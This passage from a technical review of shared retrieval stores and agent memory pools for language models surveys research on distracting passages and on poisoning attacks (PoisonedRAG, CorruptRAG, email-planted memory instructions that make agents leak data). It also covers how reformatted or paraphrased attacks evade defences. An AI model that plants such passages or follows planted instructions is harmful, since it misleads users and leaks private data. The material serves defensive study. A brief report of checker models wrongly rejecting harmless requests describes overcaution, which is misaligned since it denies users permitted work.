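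The relevant passages made a smaller difference. When every client could search them, the joint score was 2.6 points higher than when no client could. When only client 8 could search them, the average rose by 0.5 points, which may be due to chance. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that averaging passed client 8's improvement on to the other clients, but if so, it passed on very little.

*FedMosaic* (2026) describes systems that convert documents into small sets of extra model parameters, so that organisations can share the parameters without sharing the text. Averaging the parameters from every organisation lowered accuracy, partly because some documents were irrelevant to the question and partly because the parameters conflicted with one another.

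The highest scores in the CoRAG experiment came from SPLIT, in which the clients pooled no passages. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to the concentration of relevant passages. For a client deciding whether to join a store, the result also suggests that a small collection chosen for its own questions may be better training material than everyone's pooled passages.

None of the four designs measures how a client's score changes when only other clients' passages are added to its own, which is what matters most in the participation game. In a rough comparison from federated retrieval, Peng and colleagues found that searching every client's collection beat searching a single client's by 6.5% and 17% on questions about images. But their system also gives the reader numerical representations, while the local version gives it the original material, so the improvement may not come only from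 the wider search.

### Who gained, and how certain the gains are

Every client gained from joint training in every design. The smallest gain was 1.4 points, for client 8 in REL-1, where it held all the relevant passages. The other seven clients gained about 5.0 points on average. This is consistent with the client that has the most relevant passages having the least to learn from the others, which would give it the weakest reason to join.

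A single client's gain is a noisy measurement, though. With 450 test questions and a score near 30, sampling error is about 2 points for each score and up to 3 for the difference between two scores. Client 8 gained between 5.1 and 6.4 points in the other three designs, so its low gain in REL-1 could be partly bad luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for all 32 gains being positive, even though the eight clients in each design share one jointly trained model and so aren't independent tests. The published figures also don't quite agree. In SPLIT, the individual clients' gains average 7.2 points, but the overall scores imply a gain of 5.4.

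Muhamed and colleagues decided which passages each client held, so the clients in these experiments made no choices. They also had no costs, no rivals and no reason to withhold anything. The results can help estimate the payoffs of the participation game, but they are not evidence of how clients would play it.

### Which passages help during training

To find out which types of passages matter, Muhamed and colleagues changed the contents of the REL store and trained clients alone. They tested each model twice. In one test it searched only the client's test store, and in the other it searched the training store as well:

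| Passages in the training store | Exact match, test store only | Exact match, both stores |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 31.1 | 29.3 |
| Relevant only | 29.1 | 28.7 |
| Relevant and hard negatives | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| Relevant and irrelevant | 32.7 | 30.1 |
| Hard negatives and irrelevant | 25.2 | 25.6 |
| Relevant, and 10% of the others | 31.1 | 30.2 |
| Relevant, and 1% of the others | 29.3 | 30.9 |
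| None | 23.8 | 20.9 |

Adding hard negatives to the relevant passages lowered the score by 3.3 points, and adding irrelevant passages raised it by 3.6. Muhamed and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the retriever learns to rank passages higher when they make the reader more likely to answer correctly. Hard negatives confuse this training because they share many words with relevant passages, whereas irrelevant passages are easy to tell apart. The second is that irrelevant passages stop the reader from focusing too much on one misleading passage.

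The word "irrelevant" may be misleading. The retriever picks the 40 passages that look most useful, so the reader did not receive a random sample of Wikipedia. Each question had up to 45 hard negatives, enough to fill nearly every place. When Muhamed and colleagues removed them, the retriever would have replaced them with the next most similar passages, which still counted as irrelevant because they ranked below 50. The experiment may therefore have compared hard negatives with slightly easier ones.

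Discarding 90% of the hard negatives and irrelevant passages left the score unchanged at 31.1, contrary to the participation game's estimate of performance. A tenth of the store is still more than two million passages, so the retriever could easily fill its 40 places. The score probably depends on the mix of passages that reaches the reader model rather than the total in the store. Additional relevant passages also had limited value. Keeping one per question, instead of up to five, lowered the score only from 32.7 to 31.6.

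In most cases, clients did worse when they could also search the training store while answering. Its passages had been useful for other questions, but for the new ones they mostly competed with other passages for retrieval. A store that helps a group train may therefore slightly hurt the group's performance later if its questions have changed.

Muhamed and colleagues describe these scores as averages over eight clients, which would mean 3,600 test questions, but the scores may come from one client's 450 questions. In their full results, 21 of the 24 exact-match scores are whole multiples of 1/450. An average over 3,600 questions would produce only about three such scores by chance. The full store's score of 31.1 also doesn't match the 28.1 that clients training alone achieved with REL in the four-store experiment. If the scores do come from one client, differences of 3 or 4 points are not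 much larger than the sampling error.

### When training on misleading passages helps

Other researchers have deliberately trained models on misleading passages and made them more accurate. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, first measured how misleading a passage is. They gave a language model a question and a passage without the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the model answers anyway:

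$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

They then trained two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. One training set used the top search results. Another used the most distracting passages they could find or have a language model write, and half of its questions came without any relevant passage. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had these accuracies on new questions from Natural Questions:

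| Passages used in training | Relevant passage present | No relevant passage | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 56.7% | 12.8% | 40.3% |
| Top search results | 62.4% | 21.0% | 46.9% |
| Most distracting passages | 59.8% | 32.0% | 49.4% |

The model trained on distracting passages did best overall, but only because it did much better when no relevant passage was present. To answer those questions, it had to ignore all five passages and rely on what it already knew. When a relevant passage was present, it did slightly worse than the model trained on ordinary search results.

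This explains much of the conflict with CoRAG. CoRAG's test stores always contained the relevant passages, and in that situation distracting passages didn't help Amiraz and colleagues' larger model either. The test stores also held only 2.5% of Wikipedia. If that was a random sample, it would have included only about one of a question's 45 hard negatives, so the tests would have been unlikely to reveal whether a CoRAG model had learned to resist them.

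The training methods also differed. Amiraz and colleagues trained only the reader, on passages they chose. CoRAG also trained the retriever, but without labeling hard negatives as wrong. Most retrievers learn by contrastive training, in which the developer labels one passage as right and others as wrong, and the retriever learns to score them further apart. Hard negatives are useful in this kind of training because a retriever learns little from passages it can already reject.

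Even so, the source of the hard negatives matters. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (*When Hard Negatives Hurt*, 2026) trained retrievers contrastively and scored them from 0 to 100 on how near the top they ranked the relevant passages. On Natural Questions, a retriever trained on hard negatives from a real collection scored 77.2. Mixing in hard negatives written by a language model lowered the score to 74.3, because the retriever partly learned to recognize the model's style. The score rose to 78.2 when the researchers had the language model write passages that violated one specific requirement of each question, and adjusted the training to discourage the retriever from relying on style.

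An operator might therefore make some use of misleading passages by having clients label them instead of deleting them. The labels would have to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues warn that the highest-ranked "negatives" are often passages that do answer the question, and that training against those makes a retriever worse. Labelling would also reveal something about clients' private questions.

### Random passages in the prompt

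Before CoRAG, *The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that adding random documents to a prompt that contained the relevant one didn't lower a model's accuracy, and in some settings raised it. Muhamed and colleagues cite it to support their explanation about the reader's attention.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiments and got the same results under the original conditions. But those conditions were unusual. The prompt asked for at most five tokens (words or parts of words), told the model to reply "NO-RES" if it found no answer, and cut it off after 15 tokens. Mazuryk and colleagues then used each model's normal chat format, dropped the restrictions from the prompt and allowed 100 tokens. The table gives accuracy with the relevant document alone and with 14 random documents added:

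| Model | Original prompt, alone | Original prompt, 14 added | Revised prompt, alone | Revised prompt, 14 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

With the revised prompt, random documents made every model slightly worse. Under the original prompt, Llama 3 usually filled its answer with placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, when given only the relevant document. It improved greatly with random documents mostly because it did this less often when the prompt contained more documents. Mazuryk and colleagues found one exception with a different revised prompt, under which Qwen 2.5 improved by about 2 points when they added random documents.

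The replication weakens the explanation that Muhamed and colleagues borrowed from the earlier work, but it doesn't directly refute CoRAG's result, which concerns passages that a model sees during training. Nobody seems to have repeated their training experiment with a larger model, so it would be unwise to reward clients for contributing irrelevant passages, as their proposed payment rule does.

In the same replication, hard negatives lowered accuracy much more than random documents did. Under the original prompt, adding one hard negative just before the relevant document cut Llama 2's accuracy from 56% to 43%. Mazuryk and colleagues didn't repeat this test with the revised prompt, so part of the drop may also come from the original prompt's restrictions.

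### How far newer models are misled

Distracting passages still lowered accuracy in tests with more ordinary prompts. Amiraz and colleagues gave seven models the relevant passage together with one that had a distracting effect above 0.8. Accuracy fell by between 6 and 12 points, and that of the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 81% to 75%. Passages with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered the accuracy of most of the models by no more than 3 or 4 points.

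One of their questions asks which film features the song "On the Road Again". The relevant passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage mentions a popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* and explicitly calls it incorrect, but one of the smaller models still gave that title as its answer. Checking the passage for errors wouldn't have kept it out of a store, because it didn't present the belief as true.

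Better search doesn't stop passages without the answer from distracting a model. Amiraz and colleagues found that the most distracting of these passages were the ones a retriever ranked near the top. When a second model reordered the results, the top-ranked passages without the answer were even more distracting on average, because both systems had rated them as relevant.

The harm doesn't grow evenly with the number of hard negatives. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with one relevant passage and many others, and varied the proportion of hard negatives. In one test with Qwen 2.5, 58% of the total loss in accuracy came from the first 10% of hard negatives.

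They trace this to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs each part of its prompt. For passages of equal length, and ignoring the rest of the prompt, the relevant passage's share of attention is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + h\,e^{-\Delta_h} + r\,e^{-\Delta_r}}$$

where h is the number of hard negatives and r is the number of other unhelpful passages. Each Δ measures how far that type of passage falls short of the relevant one in the model's internal scoring. In a small Llama model, Gao and colleagues measured a shortfall of about 2 to 3 for hard negatives and 7 to 10 for plain filler text. With values of 2.5 and 8.3, the relevant passage gets these shares:

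| Hard negatives among the unhelpful passages | 40 unhelpful passages | 1,000 unhelpful passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 80% |
| 10% | 75% | 11% |
| 20% | 60% | 6% |
| All | 23% | 1% |

In the long prompt, the first 100 hard negatives take away most of the relevant passage's attention, and the next 100 make little difference. The effect is much more gradual with 40 passages, the number that CoRAG's reader receives. Attention isn't the same as accuracy, but Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed passages from long prompts. Removing hard negatives instead of random passages made almost no difference until the prompts were down to about 47,000 tokens, and it had a clear advantage only when hardly any hard negatives were left.

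This makes it harder to charge clients for harm. Suppose two clients each supply enough hard negatives to make up 10% of a long prompt. If either client withdrew, the other's passages would still cause most of the harm. As with duplicate passages, leave-one-out would attribute almost no harm to each client, while the Shapley value would divide the harm between them.

Newer commercial models vary. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, asked 270 questions about long documents such as financial reports and product manuals. They supplied the right document alone, with four others on similar topics, or with four unrelated documents of similar length:

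| Model | Right document alone | With four similar documents | With four unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 72.6% | 71.1% |

Similar documents lowered two models' scores by about 6 points and the third model's by less than 1. The drops for gpt-5-mini and grok-4.3 are statistically significant, but Luo and colleagues ran each test only once and call the size of the effect uncertain.

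A shared format can confuse a model more than a shared topic does. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) hid one record among 300 and asked models to retrieve a value from it. Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes when the other records were unrelated, or when they covered the same field but described different attributes. When the other records followed the same template but described different entities, its accuracy fell to 88.9%. The sample was small, and the true drop could be anywhere from 3 to 22 points. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only to 96.7%. If the result holds for business documents, firms that pool weekly price reports in a standard format could create many hard negatives without meaning to.

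None of these tests covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so it is unknown how much look-alike passages still mislead those models. The result for gemini-3.5-flash suggests the harm may be small for some of them. The tests also supply the relevant document every time, so they leave out cases where look-alikes keep it out of the top k.

### Shared notes among AI agents

A version of the pooling problem also arises when the clients are AI agents working for different users. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ShareMem, a system in which agents write short notes on how to carry out tasks. Each agent keeps its own notes and its user's preferences, and a shared pool holds notes that may be useful to others. For each task, an agent retrieves at most five notes from its own collection and the pool combined.

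Hu and colleagues tested the system with four models from 2025 and 2026. On a web navigation benchmark with 20 simulated users, sharing raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points compared with agents that had only their own notes. The average gain on personal service tasks was smaller, at about 1.8 points. On a coding test scored from 0 to 100, gains ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points.

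Sharing helped agents less when they already had relevant notes of their own. Hu and colleagues kept the web tasks the same but changed which user each belonged to. Sharing added 4.1 points when agents had no notes of their own from the websites they were using, 1.3 points when they had notes from the right website for about half of their tasks, and nothing (−0.1) when they had them for nearly all. This is firmer evidence than client 8's small gain in CoRAG that well-supplied participants gain little from a pool. If contributing has any downside for them, they would do better to stay out.

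Shared notes also made agents more dependent on the quality of other agents' work. When Hu and colleagues wrote the notes from agents' imperfect attempts instead of human demonstrations, agents with shared notes lost 5.9 points and agents with only their own notes lost 1.5. In this test, the agents' own notes came from other websites, so they may have had less influence regardless of their quality.

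Quality checks could also be too strict. In a version where agents started with no notes and learned as they went, the system accepted notes only from attempts that completed a set proportion of steps correctly. Agents with shared notes did best when the required proportion was intermediate. A very high requirement kept out bad notes but left agents with too few to use.

In one version of the experiment, agents could also retrieve other users' preferences, labelled by user. This lowered the Gemma model's score on the coding test from 57.6 to 50.1. Hu and colleagues examined failed tasks and found agents following another user's preferences despite the labels and explicit instructions not to. Seven of the ten places for preferences were reserved for the agent's own user, and three were open to other users' entries. When the researchers removed the reservation, preferences from the agent's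 own user filled fewer than two places on average.

A larger pool of notes was no better. Hu and colleagues compared three ways of building the pool for the coding test, using the Qwen model and three groups of 20 users:

| How the pool grows | Notes in the pool | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No shared pool | – | 66.4 |
| Agents merge their own notes first, then merge them into the pool | 1 to 40 | 69.3 |
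| The system writes notes for the pool directly from each work session | 67 to 82 | 65.6 |
| The system adds new notes and never revises old ones | 462 to 493 | 65.7 |

Near-duplicates in the largest pools may have taken up some of the five places without adding anything new. The system that only added notes also wrote them without looking at the existing pool, so size wasn't the only difference. Still, in this test an operator that kept every contribution would have gained nothing from sharing, while one that merged them carefully would have gained about 3 points.

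## Experiments on deliberately harmful passages

Most of the misleading passages in the experiments so far resembled an answer by accident. A hostile client, or an outsider who can write to a shared store, could also add passages to make the model give a particular wrong answer. Security researchers call this poisoning. In a typical test, they choose some questions and a false answer to each, then plant passages that support the false answers. The attack success rate is the percentage of those questions for which the model gives the false answer.

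### Why a few passages matter in a store of millions

To affect an answer, a planted passage must score highly enough for the retriever to place it in the top k, and the reader model must then base its answer on it rather than on any genuine passages retrieved with it. The size of the store offers little protection because the reader model receives only the top k passages. Five planted passages make up about 0.0002% of a store of 2.7 million, but if the model receives only five passages per question, all five may be planted.

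*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) describes PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, as the first systematic attack that plants harmful passages in a retrieval store. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question, and the reader model received five passages. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with several models and data sets. Korn objects that when planted passages fill the reader model's context, the test doesn't show whether the model can weigh conflicting evidence.

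Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, varied how many of the five passages were false. A panel of three models (Claude, Mistral Small and a small Llama model) answered 100 questions by majority vote, with some defences switched on:

| Planted passages among the five | Attack success | Average agreement within the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 94% |
| 1 | 13% | 92% |
| 2 | 42% | 90% |
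| 3 | 60% | 84% |
| 4 | 81% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 96% |

The panel agreed most when it had only planted passages to read, and in that case almost every answer was wrong. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, also found that when the reader received 50 passages and had no defence, one planted passage per question never succeeded, while five succeeded 66% of the time.

### One planted passage per question

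A single passage can do far more harm if its author intends it to. Korn tested an attack called CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as out of date and so undermines the honest passages too. The store held 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, and Korn added one malicious passage for each of 921 questions. GPT-5-mini received ten passages per question. In the ordinary pipeline, it gave the false answer to 82% of the questions it had answered correctly before the attack. The attack's inventors had reported 95% in their own tests.

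Changing how the model used the passages helped more. A recursive language model, which writes code to search and compare all the passages on a topic, cut the attack's success rate to 24%. It used the same GPT-5-mini, and without an attack it was about as accurate as the ordinary pipeline, at roughly 92%. Another design gave each passage to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate. It failed to answer 41% of questions even when no passages had been planted, although Korn's version differed from the original.

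Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, report success rates of 61% to 91% with one passage per question, but most of their stores were tiny. For Natural Questions, they added 100 planted passages to between 115 and 127 honest ones, so nearly half the store was false. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, used full-size stores, with five planted passages per question and five places to fill. Without defences, the five studies found:

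| Study | Passages in the store | Planted per question | Models | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korn | 2.68 million | 1 | GPT-5-mini | 82% |
| Lu and colleagues | About 120; 200; 9,139 | 1 | Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 86–91%; 74–80%; 61–63% |
| Mohanty and colleagues | 2.68 million; 5.23 million | 5 | Claude, Mistral Small, Llama 3.2 | 79%; 89% |
| Bin Munir and colleagues | Small subsets of three collections | 5 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 67%; 87%; 64% |
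| Chen and colleagues | 2.68 million; 5.23 million | 5 | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 90%; 90% |

The three studies that planted five passages used the PoisonedRAG method. Most of the models are small or old, and none is among the strongest available at the end of 2026. Korn cites an earlier benchmark in which systems built on Claude resisted poisoning much better than others, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

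### Checks before a passage enters the store

An operator could screen passages as clients submit them, but researchers have paid this stage little attention. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 42 studies of attacks that plant content before retrieval, but only four of defences that work mainly by checking what enters the store, tracking its source or cleaning it up.

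Simple checks do badly at catching planted passages. Mohanty and colleagues cite tests in which deleting exact duplicates had no effect on the PoisonedRAG attack, because a language model had written each passage separately. A filter for unnatural text did worse than chance, because the planted passages read fluently.

The researchers' own screen looked for suspicious patterns in each passage. It caught the planted passages on 99 of 100 questions, and the attack's success rate on the larger defended system fell from 79% to 1%. The researchers then changed the passages' formatting but kept the false claims, and the screen missed all 500 passages. Reformatting lowered the attack's success rate without defences from 79% to 56%, but the defences no longer helped, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the full set in place. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than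 one passage, the reformatted attack succeeded 85% of the time with the defences and 86% without.

The system also gave more weight to passages from trusted sources. In the experiment, every planted passage carried a label marking it as poisoned. Mohanty and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, because an operator who could label the passages correctly would already have solved the problem. The operator of a shared store at least knows which client submitted each passage. This helps once someone discovers a false passage, but until then a dishonest member's passages look as trustworthy as anyone else's.

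### Filtering what the retriever returns

Bin Munir and colleagues' system, TRIS, removes suspicious passages after retrieval. One filter groups the passages by similarity and keeps the largest group, and another looks for passages whose opening closely matches the question. An optional third has a language model compare each passage with what it already believes. Using mainly the first two, they got these results:

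| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO (web searches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the filters | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success with the filters | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Accuracy with no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Accuracy under attack, no filters | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Accuracy under attack, with the filters | 74% | 58% | 76% |

The filters recovered most of the lost accuracy, but accuracy on HotpotQA remained 16 points below its level without an attack, partly because the system had discarded legitimate passages. Mohanty and colleagues' system also discarded legitimate passages when there was no attack. If its three models disagreed, it dropped the least trusted passages and tried again. On 11 of 100 questions, it dropped a legitimate passage only because the models had phrased the same fact differently.

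Most of TRIS's benefit came from the filter that compared a passage's opening with the question. When attackers paraphrased the question, that filter caught almost nothing, and the attack success rate on Natural Questions was 32%. Turning on the third filter cut this rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

The third filter also needs a model that already knows the subject. In a small test on ten questions about events after the model's training, the filter made no judgement and kept every passage. This avoids deleting honest news, but a store of unpublished market reports would consist largely of facts the model can't check from memory.

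Chen and colleagues compared eight defences against PoisonedRAG and against a newer attack whose passages differ more from one another. The table shows average success rates for three models on HotpotQA:

| Defence | How it works | PoisonedRAG | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | Removes clusters of similar passages, then has the model assess the rest | 2% | 29% |
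| SeCon-RAG | Removes similar passages and checks for conflicts | 2% | 26% |
| RAGuard | Removes passages with odd wording or an unusually close match to the question | 6% | 64% |
| Astute RAG | Compares the passages with the model's own knowledge | 48% | 63% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate groups of passages | 68% | 70% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain which passages are useful | 79% | 81% |
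| RAGDefender | Groups passages and compares them in pairs | 92% | 91% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Looks for a consistent set of passages | 93% | 92% |

TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG still stopped most attacks, but much of their success against PoisonedRAG had depended on the planted passages resembling one another. A low attack success rate also doesn't mean the answers were right. On HotpotQA, nearly all five retrieved passages were planted, so a filter that removed them left the reader with little but its own knowledge. Readers can often answer general knowledge questions that way, but they could not answer questions about a firm's private reports.

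### Answering from separate groups of passages

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits how much a few passages can influence the answer. The model answers separately from each small group of passages, and the system keeps what enough of the answers share. If each of 50 passages forms its own group and 5 are false, the false answer can get at most five votes.

Bin Munir and colleagues tested this arrangement and found attack success rates of 1% to 5%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the rate was 68% on HotpotQA and 50% on Natural Questions. Their rates were probably higher mainly because the reader received only five passages, most or all of them planted. The two teams also used different versions of the method. RobustRAG can protect a reader only when a majority of the passage groups, or close to a majority, contain no planted passages.

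The method needs many model calls, 31 to 36 per question in Bin Munir and colleagues' tests. It can also fail on questions that require facts from two passages, because there may be no group that contains both. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was only 5% in their main test. In a smaller test of 30 questions, it reached 53% with the original settings and 67% with better ones. The researchers couldn't explain why the original settings gave such different results in the two tests.

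Asking several models about the same passages doesn't provide this protection. Mohanty and colleagues chose models from three companies, hoping the models would make different mistakes, but all three read the same false evidence.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Some methods try to identify planted passages so that the operator can remove them. RAGForensics starts after a user has reported a wrong answer, and has a language model look for the passages responsible. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which checks the passages before the model answers. It finds the words that most influence the model and raises an alarm if the same ones recur across several passages.

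With five planted passages per question and a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks on three small models and usually identified the false answer. It also raised a false alarm on 13% of unattacked questions. That rate rose to 39% when the researchers tested it on honest agreement, using 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the right answer.

These errors would make most alarms false in a store where attacks are rare. If attackers targeted 10 of every 1,000 questions, TRACE would detect about 9 of the attacks and raise about 130 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real. An operator that expelled clients on this evidence would mostly punish firms for independently reporting the same fact. TRACE would also tend to miss a single planted passage, because in this setting it starts by looking for words that recur in at least four passages.

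Tracing can still help an operator that records who contributed each passage. If a client reports a wrong answer, the operator can delete the passage responsible and examine the contributor's other submissions.

### PerMIT and community confirmation

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, have the users of a store do the checking. PerMIT manages notes that AI agents keep between sessions and can share, as in ShareMem. Notes can rise through three tiers:

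| Tier | How a note gets there | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | An agent picks it up from a web page, file or other outside source | An agent can use it only after a check of the exact text |
| Confirmed | A user, or a model acting for the user, accepts that text | That user's agent, which can reuse the text with the same tool without another check |
| Community-confirmed | Ten different users or agents accept the same text | Everyone, without another check |

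One rejection stops a shared note's promotion and sends the note to a panel of up to 31 later users who want it. Twenty acceptances clear the note, and twelve rejections remove it. One malicious reviewer therefore can't delete honest notes.

Jiang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance that a bad note becomes community-confirmed. Suppose each honest reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting the problem and the attacker controls two accounts. The attacker can supply two of the ten acceptances, so eight honest reviewers would all have to miss the problem. The chance of that is 0.4<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.07%. The chance that a panel wrongly clears a disputed note is about 0.83%, and adding the two gives a limit of 0.9% per attempt.

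This protection disappears if the attacker controls ten accounts, which is easy where anyone can create an agent. CoRAG's eight clients are too few to supply ten acceptances. If they required five and one client was malicious, four honest reviewers would all accept a bad passage about 2.6% of the time, even if their mistakes were independent.

In a simulation with 120 users, sharing confirmations saved each user an average of 2.4 required approvals, or 38%. Raising the number of acceptances needed from 3 to 14 lowered the limit on risk by a factor of 58 and added only 0.64 approvals per user. The limit was higher when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

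The researchers then had communities of AI agents build stores of notes without human help. The agents did customer service tasks for a simulated phone company, recorded what they had learned and reviewed one another's notes. Every agent in a community used the same model, so their mistakes may well have been similar. The table compares communities of 24 and 90 agents, then shows how well new agents did on other tasks with the notes from the larger community:

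| Model | Reviews per agent, 24 and 90 agents | Notes kept, 24 and 90 agents | Score with no notes | Score with PerMIT's notes | Score with unfiltered notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9 and 14.3 | 7 and 48 | 65% | 80% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.3 and 10.7 | 12 and 64 | 79% | 89% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6 and 7.2 | 10 and 45 | 96% | 97% | 100% |

The number of notes grew much faster than each agent's review work. With 12 agents, however, there were too few reviewers to settle a dispute, so disputed notes could stay frozen.

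Averaged over all four community sizes, PerMIT's notes raised Claude's score by 13.6 points and Kimi's by 11.2. GLM-5 gained only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance, and it had little room to improve. None of the three models improved detectably on banking tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the agents could already look up what they needed for those tasks, whereas the phone company tasks required experience. This fits the earlier finding that agents with relevant notes of their own gain little from a pool.

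All three models scored higher with the unfiltered notes, which suggests that the checks excluded useful material. For Claude, the filtered store held 48 notes and the unfiltered one held 71. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the differences in score were larger than chance would produce, or how the unfiltered store would have performed under attack.

To test security, Jiang and colleagues submitted 12 notes carrying direct attacks, and none became community-confirmed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if each attack had a 22% chance of working, all 12 would still fail in about one of every 20 such tests. The test also didn't count agents that accepted a bad note for their own use before the community had confirmed it. Jiang and colleagues leave for future work the case of attackers who tailor their notes to the reviewers. A false but plausible price could be harder to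 spot than a direct attack, especially for reviewers with no independent source.

In a separate test of the individual check, attackers used emails to plant instructions in an agent's memory so that it would later leak private data. Attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time on some unprotected systems. None succeeded when a language model did PerMIT's checks. However, each of the four main models wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests when it checked its own agent.

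### Attacks by members

The passage experiments generally assume that the attacker knows the exact question and can plant a false answer to it. A member of a shared store usually can't see other clients' private questions, though a rival in the same industry could guess many of them. A member could also try to affect answers about a whole topic. Xu and colleagues classify 31 of 64 attack studies as targeting unknown future questions or trying to extract unknown records, but only 2 of 56 defence studies as addressing such aims.

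Wang and colleagues divide research on federated retrieval broadly into work on choosing which clients to search and work on privacy. Few experiments involve malicious members of a federated store. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) is an exception. In its system, each owner searches its own documents and scores the possible answers, and a central hub combines the scores. The hub keeps an answer if some plausible group of honest owners would have kept it.

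Dubey and colleagues prove that the answers kept will include the right one with a probability chosen in advance, whatever the malicious owners report. They also tested the approach on a panel of language models, some of which attackers had hijacked. The drawback is that the hub may return several answers and leave the user to choose. An owner has the same influence however many passages it plants, which suggests that a pooled store could group passages by contributor before using a method like RobustRAG.

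Members can also attack joint training by sending harmful model updates. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that a jointly trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters became significantly less safe when 20% of clients were malicious. In *FedLNS* (2026), a model trained with federated averaging had 28% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, when 40% of clients were malicious than when none were. With the paper's defence the increase was 3%, but the model predicted text very poorly even without an attack. These tests did not include a retrieval store, and the passage experiments did not involve joint training, so none of them shows how planted passages would affect a system like CoRAG.

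A member also has more to lose than an outsider. In the earlier three-client example, membership was worth 44 to each client. If the operator expels clients it catches, a client can expect to lose more than it gains from sabotage worth 5 when the chance of detection is above about 11%. The threat of expulsion is weaker if the client has already copied the store or can rejoin under another name. None of these experiments includes expulsion, or a member that contributes honestly for a year and then plants one passage.

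For a client deciding whether to join, the attack success rate matters less than how many of its questions a rival would target. Suppose a rival targets 5% of the client's questions and plants one passage for each. At the success rates Korn measured, the client's overall accuracy would fall by about 3.8 percentage points with the ordinary pipeline and 1.1 with the recursive one. In CoRAG, access to relevant passages during joint training added about 2.6 points. Even a limited attack could therefore cancel the benefit of sharing, although the two systems are too different for a close comparison. The rival would probably also choose the questions on which a wrong answer would harm the client most.

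## Experiments on incentives with simulated clients, AI agents and people

In the attack experiments, the researchers decided what every client contributed. Payment and access rules matter only if clients can respond to them, and nobody seems to have studied how real firms respond in a working shared store. The closest evidence comes from simulated markets, groups of AI agents, and people playing laboratory games for small sums of money.

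### A simulated market for passages

Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *FedMark-FM*, simulated a market in which clients sell passages and other inputs to a shared language model. The other inputs include prompts and adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that adjust a model for a task. With the default weights, the operator pays client i

$$p_i = \max\big(0,\; v_i - 0.75\,u_i - 0.28\,c_i - 0.20\,e_i - 0.75\max(d_i, r_i) + 0.25\,s_i\big)$$

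and scales all payments down in proportion if they exceed its budget. The terms are:

| Term | What it measures | What the operator bases it on |
|---|---|---|
| v | Estimated Shapley value of the client's contributions | Tests of sampled groups of clients |
| u | Uncertainty of that estimate | Errors in earlier estimates |
| c | Cost | Receipts, or the client's own figure |
| e | Privacy use | How much private information the tests may reveal |
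| d | Risk that the contribution is a duplicate | Matching records of origin, or overlapping wording |
| r | Risk of manipulation | Failed hidden tests, odd timing, unusual costs |
| s | Scarcity | Whether the client improves results on a subject that few others cover |

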